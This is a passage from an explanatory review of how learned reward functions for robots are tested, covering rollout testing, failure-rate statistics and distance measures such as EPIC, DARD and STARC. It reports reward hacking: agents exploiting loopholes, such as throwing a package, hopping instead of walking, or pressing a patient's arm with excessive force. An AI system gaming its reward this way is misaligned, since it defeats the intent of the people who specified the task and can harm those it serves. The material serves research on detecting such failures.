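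With one such reward, an agent trained with DDQN, a common algorithm, scored 232,055 over 5,000 episodes, or about 46 steps per episode. An agent trained on the same reward with A2C, another common algorithm, scored 107, or about one step every 47 episodes. In 30 further runs with each algorithm, DDQN averaged about 139,000 and A2C about 15,000. The reward leads to the right behavior in the easier layouts if the agent optimizes it fully, but someone who had tested the reward only with A2C would probably have rejected it.

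### Wrong rewards that pass

A false negative gives people a reason to investigate, but a false positive looks like success. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, which the user likes least.

Suppose a robot can set a cup on a coaster, the bare table or a laptop. It uses the coaster every time until someone leaves a book there, and then it puts the cup on the laptop. There are six ways to rank the three places, and two of them put the coaster first. With five places, 24 rankings have the same favorite, and a robot that always reaches its favorite behaves the same under all of them.

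Changing how actions work can also expose an error. Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a small grid that lead to the same best route as long as every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, one of the rewards makes it worth taking a safer route with a penalty of 1 to avoid a "cliff" with a penalty of 4. In another grid experiment, described in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) found that a learned reward closely matched the true one in the original environment. But in a changed version, an agent following the learned reward would have gone to an object that destroyed the goal.

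### Policies that look better than their rewards

People can miss a wrong reward, even in the environment where the robot learned it, if they watch the policy that developed alongside it. Gleave and colleagues tested this in PointMaze, a simulation in which a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They trained new policies on four learned rewards, keeping each reward fixed, and scored the policies with the true reward. Scores closer to zero are better.

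| Reward used for training | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward values | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

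The last two rewards came from a method that trains a reward and a policy together. The original policies did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, so anyone watching them would have concluded the learning had worked. New policies trained on the same rewards did very badly. The researchers suggest the rewards were reasonable for the original policies' movements, but not for the different movements a new policy makes while learning.

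In the harder test, the researchers moved the wall. The rewards learned from reward values and from preferences still produced good policies, although a policy from the original maze would have run into the wall. A learned reward can therefore be more useful than the behavior it first produced, but people can't tell this from the original policy.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked for causes of these failures. They learned rewards from comparisons of short stretches of behavior by HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons. Longer training made the original policy better and the new policies worse. With the longest training, most comparisons were between stretches of good behavior, so the reward network probably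 learned little about how to get from bad behavior to good. People who correct a robot until it rarely makes mistakes may end up with similarly one-sided data.

In a second experiment, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original policy seldom visited the other room, and some reward networks assigned high rewards to places there by accident. Some new policies trained on a single network's reward did far better than the original policy, and almost as many did far worse. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The averaging hardly affected the original policy, so watching that policy would not have shown which reward was safer to reuse.

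These were simple simulated tasks, and longer training did not significantly increase the failures in the grid environments. New policies have performed better with other learned rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) reports that new policies trained on its repaired rewards came close to the best possible performance in simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. Longer training improved the pandemic policy but eventually made the insulin policy worse. The paper recommends training new policies for as long as the policies used during the repair were trained. That may keep the behavior good, but the insulin reward still contains an error, because optimizing it harder leads to worse treatment.

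### Tuning a reward until the behavior looks right

Designers often alternate between watching a policy and adjusting its reward. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 percent of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. To study its effects, the researchers had 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning spend an hour on the food-and-water task. Each person chose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents, and submitted the combination they thought best. The food and water could be in any two corners, and the reward was supposed to work for every layout.

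When the food and water were in neighboring corners, 25 of the 30 submitted rewards led to the right behavior under full optimization. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did. One participant's reward gave 0.5 points for each step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty, and 1 point when it was neither. On that participant's grid, the food and water were three steps apart in the easiest layout and nine in the hardest, so the agent's chance of covering the distance without becoming thirsty fell from 73 percent to 39 percent. In the hardest layout, the best policy under this reward was to stay hungry and keep collecting the half points. Someone who watched only the easiest layout would have seen the agent eat and drink as intended.

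Booth and colleagues also checked whether people had *overfitted* their rewards, or adapted them too closely to the setup they were testing. Using three standard algorithms, they retrained agents on all the rewards from 22 people who had tried several and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layout. For 15 of the 22 (68 percent), a reward the person had rejected beat the submitted one by at least 20,000 points with at least one algorithm. One person had rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

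This is a broad definition of overfitting, since losing with one of three algorithms was enough. The researchers also did not use the algorithm settings people had submitted, so a submitted reward may have been the best choice for the person's own setup. The result still shows that good behavior during tuning was weak evidence of how the reward would do with another optimizer. The study covered only one small task, but that makes it more surprising that over half of the submitted rewards failed in some layout.

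Published rewards for self-driving cars contain larger errors. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers and examined ten in detail. In nine of the ten, they could calculate the reward for a car that stays parked and for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards gave the car that crashed the higher score.

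They then calculated how much risk each reward would accept. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, with all the others ending in a crash. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

R(parked) = p · R(success) + (1 − p) · R(crash)

For example, if a successful trip earns 100, a crash −50 and staying parked 0, then p is one third. Under such a reward, driving is better than staying parked even if three trips in five end in a crash. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometer as that driver has. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by the standards of real roads.)

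All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. The designers would have seen and removed any spectacular loopholes, which probably explains why the review found none. But a car that can usually reach its destination doesn't have to choose between a certain crash and staying parked, so its driving may not reveal that the reward ranks the crash higher. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers train the final policy for longer than the ones they watched during tuning, which gives it more opportunity to exploit any remaining errors.

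### A harder test

These failures suggest a procedure for testing a corrected reward:

1. Keep some scenes out of the correction process. Before the corrections begin, the team sets aside scenes in which nobody will correct the robot or tune its reward. If the robot fails in one of them and the team changes the reward in response, that scene becomes an inspected case, and the next test needs new scenes.
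2. Vary whatever stayed the same in the inspected scenes. If the laptop was always at the center of the table, the team should move it, remove it, and change where the arm starts and ends. If the coaster was always free, someone should cover it.
3. Freeze the reward and optimize it from scratch. A learning robot should train several new policies from different random starting points, for longer than before and preferably with a second algorithm. An arm that plans its paths should also try a finer planner, which in the earlier example found the path just beside the laptop.

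When a rollout goes wrong, the team can use the learned reward to score the path the robot took and a similar path without the mistake. Knox and colleagues recommend this comparison for finding loopholes. If the bad path scores higher, the reward is wrong. If the good path scores higher, the robot failed to find or follow it, and changing the reward could make a good objective worse.

Training new policies from scratch on a reward can uncover errors in it that ordinary behavior seldom reaches. Gleave and colleagues built a reward for PointMaze that matched the true one everywhere except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. Random movement rarely reached that spot, and an expert was even less likely to go there, but new policies trained on this reward scored −30.4. Rollouts still provide evidence only about the situations that come up during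 testing. If the spot had been behind a locked door, the new policies could have passed, and the error would have appeared once someone opened the door.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the robot fails in a share p of all scenes. The chance that it passes n independently chosen scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that n clean scenes leave plausible at 95 percent confidence:

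p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. They gave it for samples larger than 30. The table uses the exact formula and assumes ten seconds per rollout.

| Clean scenes | Upper limit on the failure rate | Time to watch |
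|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 60 | 4.9% | 10 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 50 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8 hours 20 minutes |

Sixty clean scenes thus put the failure rate below about 5 percent. A robot that carries 100 cups a day could still have five accidents a day at that rate. Robotics experiments often use fewer trials. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) ran ten for each method and task, and calculates that ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of only 72 percent. For 20 out of 20, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives 83.2 percent. (Both use two-sided intervals, which are somewhat more cautious than the 3/n rule.)

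If the robot fails in some scenes, the team needs to test more scenes to reach the same limit. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates an exact upper limit on the failure rate from the number of failures and approves a policy only if that limit is below a threshold chosen in advance. With a threshold of 5 percent and 95 percent confidence, a robot needs 59 scenes if it never fails, 93 if it fails once and 124 if it fails twice. Showing that a correction improved a robot can take even more trials. According to *Physical AI*, reliably distinguishing a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 trials per policy.

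The calculation also requires independent scenes. If a team tests 12 layouts five times each, it has 60 rollouts but only 12 independent tests for bad layouts. The upper limit on the share of bad layouts is then 22 percent, not 5. Testing revised versions until one passes also weakens the evidence. Suppose ten corrected versions of a robot each fail in 5 percent of scenes. Each version has less than a 5 percent chance of passing 60 scenes, but there is a 38 percent chance that at least one of the ten passes. A team that keeps revising until a version passes should test that version again on new scenes.

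The 5 percent limit applies only to scenes drawn in the same way as the test scenes. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) first defines a distribution of environments, which can include the objects, their positions, the lighting and the table's texture, and then draws test environments from it independently. Suppose a robot carries coffee over a laptop only when the laptop is at the edge of the table. In an office where that happens in one scene out of a hundred, the robot has a 55 percent chance of passing 60 random scenes, and the limit is correct. In an office where people push their laptops to the edge to make room for papers, the robot may fail in a third of scenes.

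Scenes that a team varied on purpose don't show how often the robot will fail in normal use, so the team also needs scenes drawn at random from the place where the robot will work.

### What rollouts catch that other tests miss

A person can test the fix by watching new behavior without knowing the true reward, because they only have to recognize that carrying coffee over a laptop is bad. Comparing reward functions directly requires a trustworthy one as a reference, which researchers usually have only in benchmarks.

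Rollouts also test the whole robot. Suppose the arm has learned the right weights, a = 4 and b = 0, but its planner runs out of time and returns the first path it found, straight over the laptop. A single rollout would show this problem, which inspecting the weights would miss. The same goes for a camera that fails to detect the laptop or a joint that doesn't follow the plan.

A person who watches the robot can also notice things that a success score leaves out. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, compared two automatic systems that write a reward, train a policy and revise the reward. The first saw only numbers such as the success rate, while the second used a model that can interpret video to look at the rollouts. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. The first system produced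 a humanoid that threw the package there, which counted as a success. The second identified the throwing as a mistake and revised the reward until the humanoid pushed the package. Over four humanoid tasks, the two systems had similar success rates, but another AI model, which judged five videos of each policy, found that the second system's policies followed the instructions better. The comparison doesn't show whether people would have agreed.

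## Measuring the distance between reward functions

A researcher who has a trusted *reference* reward can compare a learned reward function with it directly, without training a policy. The comparison covers behavior that the robot would never choose, whereas rollouts show only the behavior that the learned function ranks highest.

Subtracting one reward function from another doesn't measure how differently they would make a robot behave, for two reasons that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) give in *STARC*. Doubling every reward leaves the robot's choices unchanged, but the doubled function differs from the original by a large amount if the rewards are large. A reward function and its negative lead to opposite behavior, but the difference between them is tiny if all their values are tiny.

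### Comparing the coffee objectives

Gleave and colleagues describe a simple method, *episode return correlation*. The researcher takes a set of trajectories, adds up the reward of each one under both functions, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two lists of totals. The distance is then

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

Correlation doesn't depend on scale or added constants, so doubling every reward leaves the distance unchanged. If plotting one list against the other gives a rising straight line, ρ is 1 and the distance is 0. Uncorrelated lists have a distance of about 0.71, and perfectly negatively correlated lists have a distance of 1.

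In the coffee example, the person's weights (a = 4, b = 0) assign a cost of 14 to the straight path and 12 to the detour in scene A, and 10 and 16 in scene B. The wrong objective (a = 0, b = 4) assigns 14 and 12 in both scenes. In scene A alone, the two lists of costs are identical, so the distance is 0. Across both scenes, each list averages 13, and the differences from that average are 1, −1, −3 and 3 for the person, and 1, −1, 1 and −1 for the wrong objective. The products of the paired differences add up to −4. Dividing this sum by √20 × √4, the product of the magnitudes of the two lists of differences, gives ρ = −0.45 and a distance of 0.85.

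| Learned weights | Scene A only | Scenes A and B equally | Scene B in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| a = 0, b = 4 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

With the objective in the first row, the robot chooses the correct path in both scenes, but the objective's distance isn't 0 when scene B is included. In scene B, this objective makes the straight path only 2 units better, while the person's weights make it 6 units better. Because of this error, the robot is indifferent between the straight path and a needless detour on an empty table.

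The last column shows how much the result depends on the choice of trajectories. If scene B makes up 1 percent of them, the wrong objective has a distance of only 0.20, even though the robot still loses 6 units every time it encounters scene B.

The distance based on episode return correlation can also be above zero for two objectives that produce the same behavior. Suppose a robot has the person's exact objective, except for an extra penalty of 10 on every path in scene B. The robot cannot choose which scene it is in, so the penalty never affects its behavior, but the distance is 0.54 when both scenes count equally. Potential shaping can also change the distance without changing behavior when trajectories start in different states. Gleave and colleagues show that enough shaping can push the distance toward 0 or toward 1, whatever the original rewards were.

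### EPIC

*Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison*, or EPIC, is the distance that Gleave and colleagues propose instead. It compares rewards on *transitions*, single steps in which action a leads from state s to state s′. The first step removes potential shaping by replacing each reward R with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are independent random states, A is a random action, and E is the average over them. The averages estimate each state's contribution to the shaping and subtract it. For example, a reward might consist only of shaping, with h equal to 5 over the middle of the table and 0 elsewhere. If γ is 0.9 and half of the random states lie in the middle, h averages 2.5. A step into the middle earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The three averages add −2.475, −2.25 and +0.225, which brings the total to 0.

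The second step calculates the correlation between the two cleaned rewards over a *coverage distribution*, which specifies the transitions used in the comparison and how much each one counts. The transitions might come from rollouts of a robot that moves at random. The third step turns the correlation into a distance with the same formula as before.

Because of the square root in that formula, the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. If the reference is hard to evaluate, a benchmark's designers can build a stand-in once that is easier to evaluate and measure its distance from the reference. If that distance is 0.02, a learned reward that is 0.10 from the stand-in is at most 0.12 from the reference.

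EPIC can distinguish rewards that produce the same rollouts. For example, the two rewards for the small grid with the cliff have an EPIC distance of 0.27.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance D limits regret. A robot that follows the best policy for the learned reward, instead of the best policy for the true reward R, loses at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. At any moment, neither of the two policies may make a transition more than K times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. If either policy makes a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no K is large enough and the theorem doesn't apply. Otherwise, the limit holds even in environments where nobody has tested the robot.

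The limit is loose. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, their overall size is close to 1, γ is 0.99 and K is 10, the theorem limits the robot's loss to 16,000 × D. No policy could lose more than 200 under these conditions, so the theorem is informative only for distances below 0.0125, or correlations above about 0.9997. It does guarantee that regret goes to zero as the distance does.

### The Mirage reward

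Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on the rewards from PointMaze, the simulation in which a point moves around a wall to a goal. They took the transitions from a policy that moved at random, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two. The table shows the distances from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000.

| Reward | Random coverage | Expert coverage | Mixed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward values | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 |
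| Learned from preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states | 572 | 520 | 404 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 |

The four learned rewards keep the same order in every column, and new policies trained on the two with large distances failed. Policies also failed when trained on Mirage, a reward the researchers built with a false goal on the far side of the wall. Yet under expert coverage Mirage's distance is 0.05, the same as the estimated distance between the true reward and itself. The expert never went near the false goal, so the comparison hardly included the only place where Mirage differs from the true reward.

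Mixed coverage exposed the error because the expert's moves got the point around the wall and the random moves then took it off the direct route. The researchers recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions. Coverage can also be too broad, since most transitions between independently drawn states are impossible.

For the coffee robot, comparing rewards only on expert behavior would leave out paths over the laptop. The comparison also needs these bad paths, taken from scenes that vary the laptop's position widely.

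### DARD and impossible movements

EPIC's cleaning step has a similar problem with jumps. Because it pairs random states, it evaluates the reward for moving from one end of a room to the other in a single step. A hand-written formula may give a sensible value for such a jump, but a neural network trained only on real movements gives an arbitrary one, and the error spreads to the cleaned reward of ordinary steps.

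Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replace the random states with states the robot could plausibly reach. Their distance, DARD, uses

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state reachable from s by a random action, and S″ is one reachable from s′ in the same way. The correlation and the conversion to a distance stay the same. The last term pairs S′ with an S″ that follows from s′, so a few steps remain unrealistic, but they are much closer to real movements than EPIC's jumps.

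In one test, an agent had to reach a goal among bouncing balls. A network trained to predict a shaped version of the true reward produced policies at least as good as those trained on the true reward itself. Under random coverage, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.69, about what unrelated functions would have, while its DARD distance was 0.03. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, EPIC ranked the worse of two learned rewards as closer to the true reward. The reward whose policies scored 82.3 had an EPIC distance of 0.182, and the one whose policies scored 32.8 had a distance of 0.165. Their DARD distances were 0.050 and 0.064, which is the right order, though the gap is small for such different policies.

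DARD requires a model of how the robot and its surroundings move, and it assumes that they will move the same way when the robot is in use. EPIC doesn't assume this, so it's the more cautious choice if the robot may get a different arm. Wulfe and colleagues also found that DARD works poorly when all the movements available from a state earn nearly the same reward, because the comparison then picks up mostly noise. This happens when time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly with distance.

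When transitions are scarce, both methods have few samples to average over. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proposes another variant for that case.

### STARC and regret bounds on both sides

STARC, short for *Standardised Reward Comparison*, is a family of distances that also removes S′-redistribution, the harmless shifting of reward between an action's possible outcomes. One member starts by replacing each reward with

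E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

The average runs over the outcomes S′ that action a can have in state s. V(s) is the long-run reward from s under some fixed policy, such as moving at random. Averaging over outcomes removes the redistribution, so for the cup on the unsteady table, a reward of 10 for upright and −10 for tipped becomes the same as −10 for upright and 10 for tipped. The V terms remove potential shaping, because adding shaping with h lowers V(s) by exactly h(s) and the changes cancel.

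The method then divides each result by its size and measures the distance between the two. This distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way in that environment.

Skalse and colleagues prove that each such distance d limits the worst-case regret from above and below:

L · range · d ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U · range · d

Worst-case regret here is the most true reward a robot can lose by switching from one policy to another that scores at least as high under the learned reward. The range is the difference in true reward between the best and the worst policy. L and U are positive constants that don't depend on the two rewards. The upper limit ensures that no such switch loses much true reward when the distance is small, and the lower limit ensures that at least one does when the distance is large. That switch may be between two policies the robot would never use,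 so a large distance doesn't prove that this robot will behave badly. The proofs cover environments with finitely many states and actions.

EPIC gives no lower limit on how much reward the robot loses, and its upper limit depends on the size of the rewards instead of the range between the best and worst policies. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, worth 1,000 and −1,000, and the best and worst policies differ by only one point in expected total reward. A guarantee that the robot loses at most 50 points would then allow it to follow the worst policy, even though 50 is small compared with rewards of 1,000.

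Skalse and colleagues compared the methods on 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between each distance and the regret of the best policies was 0.856 for STARC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. A different way of measuring size and distance raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. Such choices mattered even more for the other methods, and one choice lowered the correlation for EPIC's cleaning step to 0.052.

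The researchers could calculate every reward exactly in these environments, so the test doesn't show how well STARC works with a network's arbitrary outputs or a small sample. A second experiment, in Reacher, suggests that sampling can badly distort the distances. On the scale used there, opposite rewards should be 2 apart and unrelated ones about 1.41.

| Reward compared with the true one | Expected distance | Estimate |
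|---|---|---|
| The true reward with random shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| A second, less important target added | Small | 1.26 |
| Random reward | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.71 |

The estimated distances rank the reward functions correctly, but a reward equivalent to the true one appears to be almost halfway to its opposite. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to noise that can only increase the estimate. A team that set a limit of, say, 0.5 would have rejected a perfect reward. A team can measure the noise in its own setup by including a shaped copy of the reference reward in every comparison.

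A distance with guarantees is also useful for proofs. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses STARC to prove that a very mild mistake in the assumed model of how people act can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

### Low average error with high regret

Researchers usually report a simpler figure, the average error on data like the training data. Suppose scene B makes up 1 percent of a coffee robot's test cases. The wrong objective, a = 0 and b = 4, gets every cost in scene A right and is off by 4 on both paths in scene B, so its average error is only 0.04, but its regret in scene B is 6. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and colleagues, concludes more generally that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

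The constant K from the EPIC bound helps explain why. If a robot meets each situation at most K times as often as it appears in the test data, the robot's average error is at most K times the average error in those data. In an office where a third of the scenes are like scene B, K is about 33, and the average error rises from 0.04 to 1.33.

Optimization can raise K even if the office doesn't change. The Mirage reward, for example, drew policies toward a spot that random coverage hardly included. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound of this kind for language models, with one term for the error on the training data and another for how far the optimized policy moves from that data. One remedy is to keep updating the reward. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), periodically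 retraining the reward model, with weights that adjust for the policy's current behavior, significantly improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks.

### Finding a reference

In a benchmark, the researchers have usually written the true reward themselves. For example, *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses EPIC to check whether fine-tuning brought vision-language reward models closer to the true reward. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances when data with true rewards are available. Someone teaching a robot at home has no true reward function to compare against, which is why the robot has to learn one.

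Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards from different methods or data. If several are close together, they are more likely to be right. This helps catch accidental errors but not shared ones. Ten methods that all learned from the correction in scene A, with the same default rule, could produce the same wrong weights.

Comparing the robot's new reward with its reward from before the correction can also help find side effects. In the coffee example, the robot started with a = 0 and b = 0. On an empty table, raising only the laptop's weight to 3 leaves both costs unchanged, so the distance between the old and new rewards there is 0. Raising both weights to 3 reverses the order of the two paths, and the distance is 1. The person never meant to change anything about empty tables, so a distance of 1 there indicates a side effect, though this comparison can't show whether an intended change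 was right.

Distance from a reference reward may be a poor guide to a reward's quality, even when experts wrote the reference. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards written by a language model with the expert-written reward used to train a champion-level racing agent. A reward's correlation with the expert reward was only weakly related to how well its agent placed in races (a correlation of −0.177). Some agents with unusual rewards beat the champion-level agent, so distance from the expert reward would have been a bad reason to reject them.

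*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports reference reward functions that reward bad behavior. In simulated walking and crawling tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple programs that made the robot hop backward or rock in place, and these earned about as much. Only two people rated the videos, both members of the research team, but hopping is clearly not walking. A learned reward at distance 0 from such a reference would have the same loophole.

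### Using a person's rankings as the reference

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a person's choices between pairs of trajectories as the reference. Their *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* measures how well a reward's ranking of the same pairs agrees with the person's:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only according to the person. The coefficient runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Potential shaping doesn't affect it as long as the compared trajectories start from the same state or the same mix of states.

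If the person compares the two paths in scene A only, the wrong coffee objective scores 1. If they also compare the two paths in scene B, the objective matches their preference on one pair but not the other, and scores 0. The coefficient can also reveal errors in second choices. A robot that prefers the coaster, then the laptop, then the bare table agrees with its owner on two of the three pairs and scores 0.33, even though it uses the coaster every time.

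A person can also rank options with uncertain outcomes. In a driving example from Muslimani and colleagues, a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, so the reward function ranks it above a parked car. Suppose a person would rather leave that car parked but otherwise agrees with this ranking. The four options make six pairs, and the two rankings match on five, for a coefficient of 0.67. The one disagreement is about whether the car should drive at all, so the team should read the list of disagreements as well as the score.

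In a first study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for the food-and-water task. They chose rewards that led to good policies 41 percent more often when they saw the coefficient than when they saw only the reward functions.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners the harder task of tuning eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and ranked 148 pairs of video clips, and each practitioner saw 15 of these pairs. All the practitioners could see how much reward their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient, updated after every change.

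The researchers then trained new policies on the final rewards, and these landed on the pad in 63 percent of runs if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and in 20 percent otherwise. The difference was significant in a one-sided test, and the group with the coefficient reported a 30 percent lower workload. But the groups were very small, and the figures for the five people without the coefficient (a mean of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20) are exactly what would result if one person's reward always worked and the other four never did. Tuning also still took many adjustments, an average of 44 with the coefficient and 50 without.

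A score based on few rankings is unreliable. To save computing time, Ma and colleagues used the coefficient to discard unpromising rewards before training. Their rankings came from an AI model that looked at driving data and video. The model agreed with human judges 74 percent of the time, while humans agreed with each other 79 percent of the time. When they later tested whether the coefficient could predict which of two trained agents the model would rank higher, it took about 100 rankings to do comfortably better than guessing. The racing system had collected ten per round for at most four rounds, so they concluded that the filter had probably not helped much.

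Sampling error accounts for part of this. If a reward agrees with a person on 80 percent of all possible pairs, its measured agreement will typically be off by about 13 percentage points on ten random pairs and by 4 points on 100. With ten pairs, a good reward can easily score below a mediocre one.

The coefficient also works with a written reference. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, test learned rewards by how closely their rankings of 500 trajectories match the true reward's ranking. They collected the trajectories at different stages of training a policy so that the set would include both poor and good behavior.

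### When to use distances and when to use rollouts

If a team has a reference it trusts, a distance makes a good first test because it is quick to compute. Gleave and colleagues needed 17 seconds for a rough version of one set of EPIC comparisons, while training one full racing agent takes about ten days, so the team can check the reward after every correction. DARD suits a learned network on a robot whose movements won't change, while EPIC suits a robot whose body or surroundings may change. STARC has the strongest guarantees if the team can calculate it exactly or has measured the noise. Whichever distance the team uses, the coverage has to include scenes and paths that nobody corrected.

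If there is no reference reward function, a person can judge which trajectory is better in each of 100 or more pairs, drawn from varied scenes and including bad trajectories. The team discards the candidate rewards that conflict with these judgments on anything important and trains policies only on the rest. It then watches rollouts in scenes where the remaining rewards lead to different paths.

In either case, rollouts are necessary before anyone relies on the robot, because comparing rewards doesn't test its planner or its camera. Optimization also leads the robot to places that the coverage left out, like Mirage's false goal. Watching rollouts is not enough when the important quantities are hard to see. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, people's ratings of whether a robot had completed its task correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score for simple arm movements, but at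 only 0.26 for humanoid robots. One robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. A team testing such a robot should record force as well as video.

The two tests can also give conflicting results. If the distance is small but the robot behaves badly, either it has reached situations that the coverage left out or its planner has failed. If the distance is large but every rollout looks fine, the team should search for a scene where the best path under the learned reward differs from the best path under the reference. For the coffee robot with a = 0 and b = 4, that search would find scene B.

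## Short tests designed to verify an objective

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for a short test that a person can give to any robot, and that a robot passes only if its objective is right. Besides asking what the robot would do next, a tester might ask how much reward it assigns to a situation or which of two paths it ranks higher.

A test that verifies an objective needs to be short because people have to supply the right answers. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot policies, human verdicts can apply to any task and come closest to what the task was meant to achieve, but they are costly.

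### Exact and approximate alignment

A robot with policy π is *approximately aligned* in an environment, to within ε, if

V*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every state s

V*(s) is the highest true reward that any policy could earn from state s onward, and V(s) is the true reward the robot earns with π. The difference is the robot's regret. *Exact alignment* means that ε is zero, so the robot has no regret from any starting state.

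The choice of ε, the regret the person tolerates, can change which questions belong in the test. With the person's weights of a = 4 for the laptop and b = 0 for the center, taking the wrong path gives a regret of 6 in scene B, where the laptop lies under the detour, and a regret of 2 in scene A, the shifted scene and the empty-table scene. If ε is 2, a robot can fail only in scene B. A robot could then carry coffee over the laptop in scene A and still pass the test.

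### Why fitting the person's behavior is not enough

A natural test would check whether the robot's reward belongs to the consistent reward set, meaning that the person's best behavior is also optimal under the robot's reward. That condition is too weak. Suppose the robot has a third weight, c, on path length, which has been 1 so far. The detour is then among the best paths in scene A if

a + b ≥ 2c

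Setting all three weights to zero satisfies this inequality and every other one of its kind. An all-zero reward gives every path the same score, so the person's behavior and pouring the coffee onto the laptop are both optimal.

Brown and colleagues therefore use a smaller set. The *aligned reward set* contains the rewards under which every optimal policy is also optimal for the person. If the person has a single best action in each state, a reward with weights w belongs to the set when

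w · (Φ(s, best action) − Φ(s, other action)) > 0

for every state and every other action. Here Φ(s, action) lists the discounted feature totals that result from taking the action in s and then behaving as the person wants. These are the half-spaces of the consistent reward set without their boundaries. The change removes the all-zero reward, along with every reward that merely ties the right action with a wrong one.

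Weights drawn at random almost never produce an exact tie, but a missing feature easily can. If two paths are equally long and only one passes over a phone, a robot without a phone feature is indifferent between them, so it may choose the correct path during the test and the wrong one the next day.

### Removing redundant questions

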